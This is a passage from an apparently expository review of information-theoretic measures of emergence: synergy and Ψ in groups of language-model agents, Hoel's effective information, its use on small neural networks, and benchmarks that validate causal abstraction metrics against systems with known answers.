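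Riedl and Rosas report that both Ψ and the pairwise synergy were significantly above zero. Only the groups whose agents were told to think about the other agents showed a clear rise in the information three agents jointly provided about the next error. Synergy and redundancy in combination predicted whether a group succeeded (p = 0.014), but neither did alone. Because the prompts were assigned at random, the differences between conditions are evidence that the prompts changed how the groups behaved.

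Shared feedback could produce some of the measured emergence. The total error determines the feedback every agent receives, so it can help predict the next total even if the agents take no account of one another. Riedl reports that the results hold up against a baseline model that reacts over time but contains no synergy between agents. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the baseline imitates agents that merely follow the feedback.

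The second redundancy rule is a weaker check than it seems. Riedl used I_min for the main results and minimum mutual information as the check, describing minimum mutual information as conservative because it tends to overestimate redundancy. But a higher redundancy estimate also raises the synergy estimate, which makes the check more lenient about synergy. Both rules can also give positive synergy for unrelated agents, so they could give the same wrong result. The result for Ψ doesn't have this weakness, because it uses neither rule.

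### Effective information

A rival approach does not use the observed data. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, objects that measures built on mutual information depend on how often each state occurs, whereas causation should not. For example, a gate that copies its input works the same way however often each input occurs, but the mutual information between its input and output changes. It is 1 bit if 0 and 1 are equally common, 0.08 bits if the input is 1 only once in a hundred times, and zero if the input never varies.

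Effective information avoids this because the experimenter sets the input to every possible state equally often and measures the resulting mutual information. For the copying gate, effective information is always 1 bit. In Hoel's original theory, a system was causally emergent if a coarser description of it had more effective information than the detailed one.

In a system with four states, each of the first three leads at random to one of those three, and the fourth always leads to itself. The four-state description has 0.81 bits of effective information. Merging the first three states into one leaves two states that each always lead to themselves, which raises the effective information to 1 bit.

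The gain of 0.19 bits comes from the interventions. The experimenter starts the system in one of the first three states three-quarters of the time in the detailed description, but only half the time in the coarse description. If the share were three-quarters in both, the coarse description would also have 0.81 bits. The data processing inequality ensures that merging states can't add information if the input distribution stays the same. Critics have objected to the uniform interventions, and Hoel concedes that a theory of emergence should not rely on them.

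Hoel's new version scores how reliably causes determine effects and how specifically effects identify their causes. When calculated from entropies, the score equals the effective information divided by its maximum, the logarithm of the number of states. Hoel reports that this version shows gains at larger scales even without uniform interventions. In the four-state system with matched interventions, the score rises from 0.41 to 0.81, but only because the maximum falls from 2 bits to 1. The effective information is 0.81 bits in both descriptions. Measurements cannot settle whether this counts as extra causation or as a more compact description, because the answer depends on definitions.

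In *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory* (2020), Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel measured effective information in small networks. They replaced a layer's activations with independent random values, sorted the activations of that layer and the next into bins, and computed the mutual information between the two layers. One network classified iris flowers, and the other classified the digits 0 to 4 from images reduced to 5 by 5 pixels. The effective information changed most while the error was falling fastest, and hardly changed during overfitting.

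Choosing the inputs removes the dependence on the data but not on the bins. For a single connection, the measured value rose with the weight and then fell, peaking at a weight of about 1.3 for tanh. Mattsson and colleagues found the same shape with 8, 16, 32 and 64 bins, although the height changed. The fall at large weights is the saturation effect from the critics' three-neuron model, and here too the exact information is infinite at any nonzero weight.

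Sampling was also a problem. Mattsson and colleagues used 10 million random inputs and checked that the estimates levelled off in layers of up to six neurons. But their digit network has 25 inputs. Even with only eight bins per input, there are about 4 × 10²² possible patterns, so practically every sample is unique. Counting then leaves no uncertainty about the next layer once the input is known, so the estimate is just the entropy of that layer's binned activations and can level off at a value that is too high.

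Random inputs also include combinations of activations that the trained network would never produce. They are suitable for describing the connections themselves, but they make the value harder to relate to generalization, which depends on the inputs a network receives in practice.

### Tests with known answers

Testing a measure on systems whose workings are known can reveal such failures before anyone applies it to a language model. Riedl and Rosas recommend starting with logic gates. Even for these, the correct amount of synergy may depend on the rule used to calculate it. An AND gate with two random inputs has 0.31 bits of synergy under the rule in their appendix and 0.50 bits under minimum mutual information. XOR is a more reliable test because all rules without negative parts give it 1 bit.

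Unlike the gates, the random walkers can test whether a measure tracks the strength of an interaction over time. Integrated information compares how well a whole system predicts its future with how well its separate parts predict theirs. Over short intervals, it rose with the coupling between two walkers. This relationship reversed over long intervals, and also when the centre of mass replaced one walker in the calculation. Someone analysing a neural network usually can't tell which of these situations applies.

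*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test built from ten systems, including a gas, a predator-prey population, a processor and a small transformer compiled from a known program. Each system has an accepted high-level explanation and altered versions that make that explanation wrong. The researchers tried more than thirty measures to see which could distinguish valid explanations from invalid ones.

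The information bottleneck objective often gave valid explanations poor scores, because it responded to details of the distributions that had nothing to do with cause and effect. In six further experiments designed to expose subtle errors, only the paper's own measure detected every error. This measure sets a high-level variable to some value, puts the detailed system into a matching state, and compares what happens next in both. It also disturbs the low-level variables that the explanation treats as irrelevant, to check that they are. In most cases, about 30 interventions were enough to detect an invalid explanation.

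Méloux and colleagues designed both the benchmark and the winning measure, so other groups should test the measure on new systems. The information-theoretic measures they describe do not include Ψ or effective information, and a valid explanation need not involve synergy. But many claims of emergence include a high-level explanation, for example that a group of agents acts as a unit that corrects its total error. Changing that total while leaving the agents free to respond would test this explanation more directly than another estimate of Ψ. Exposing an explanation that fails on a fraction p of inputs takes on the order of 1/p interventions, so finding rare errors requires many of them.
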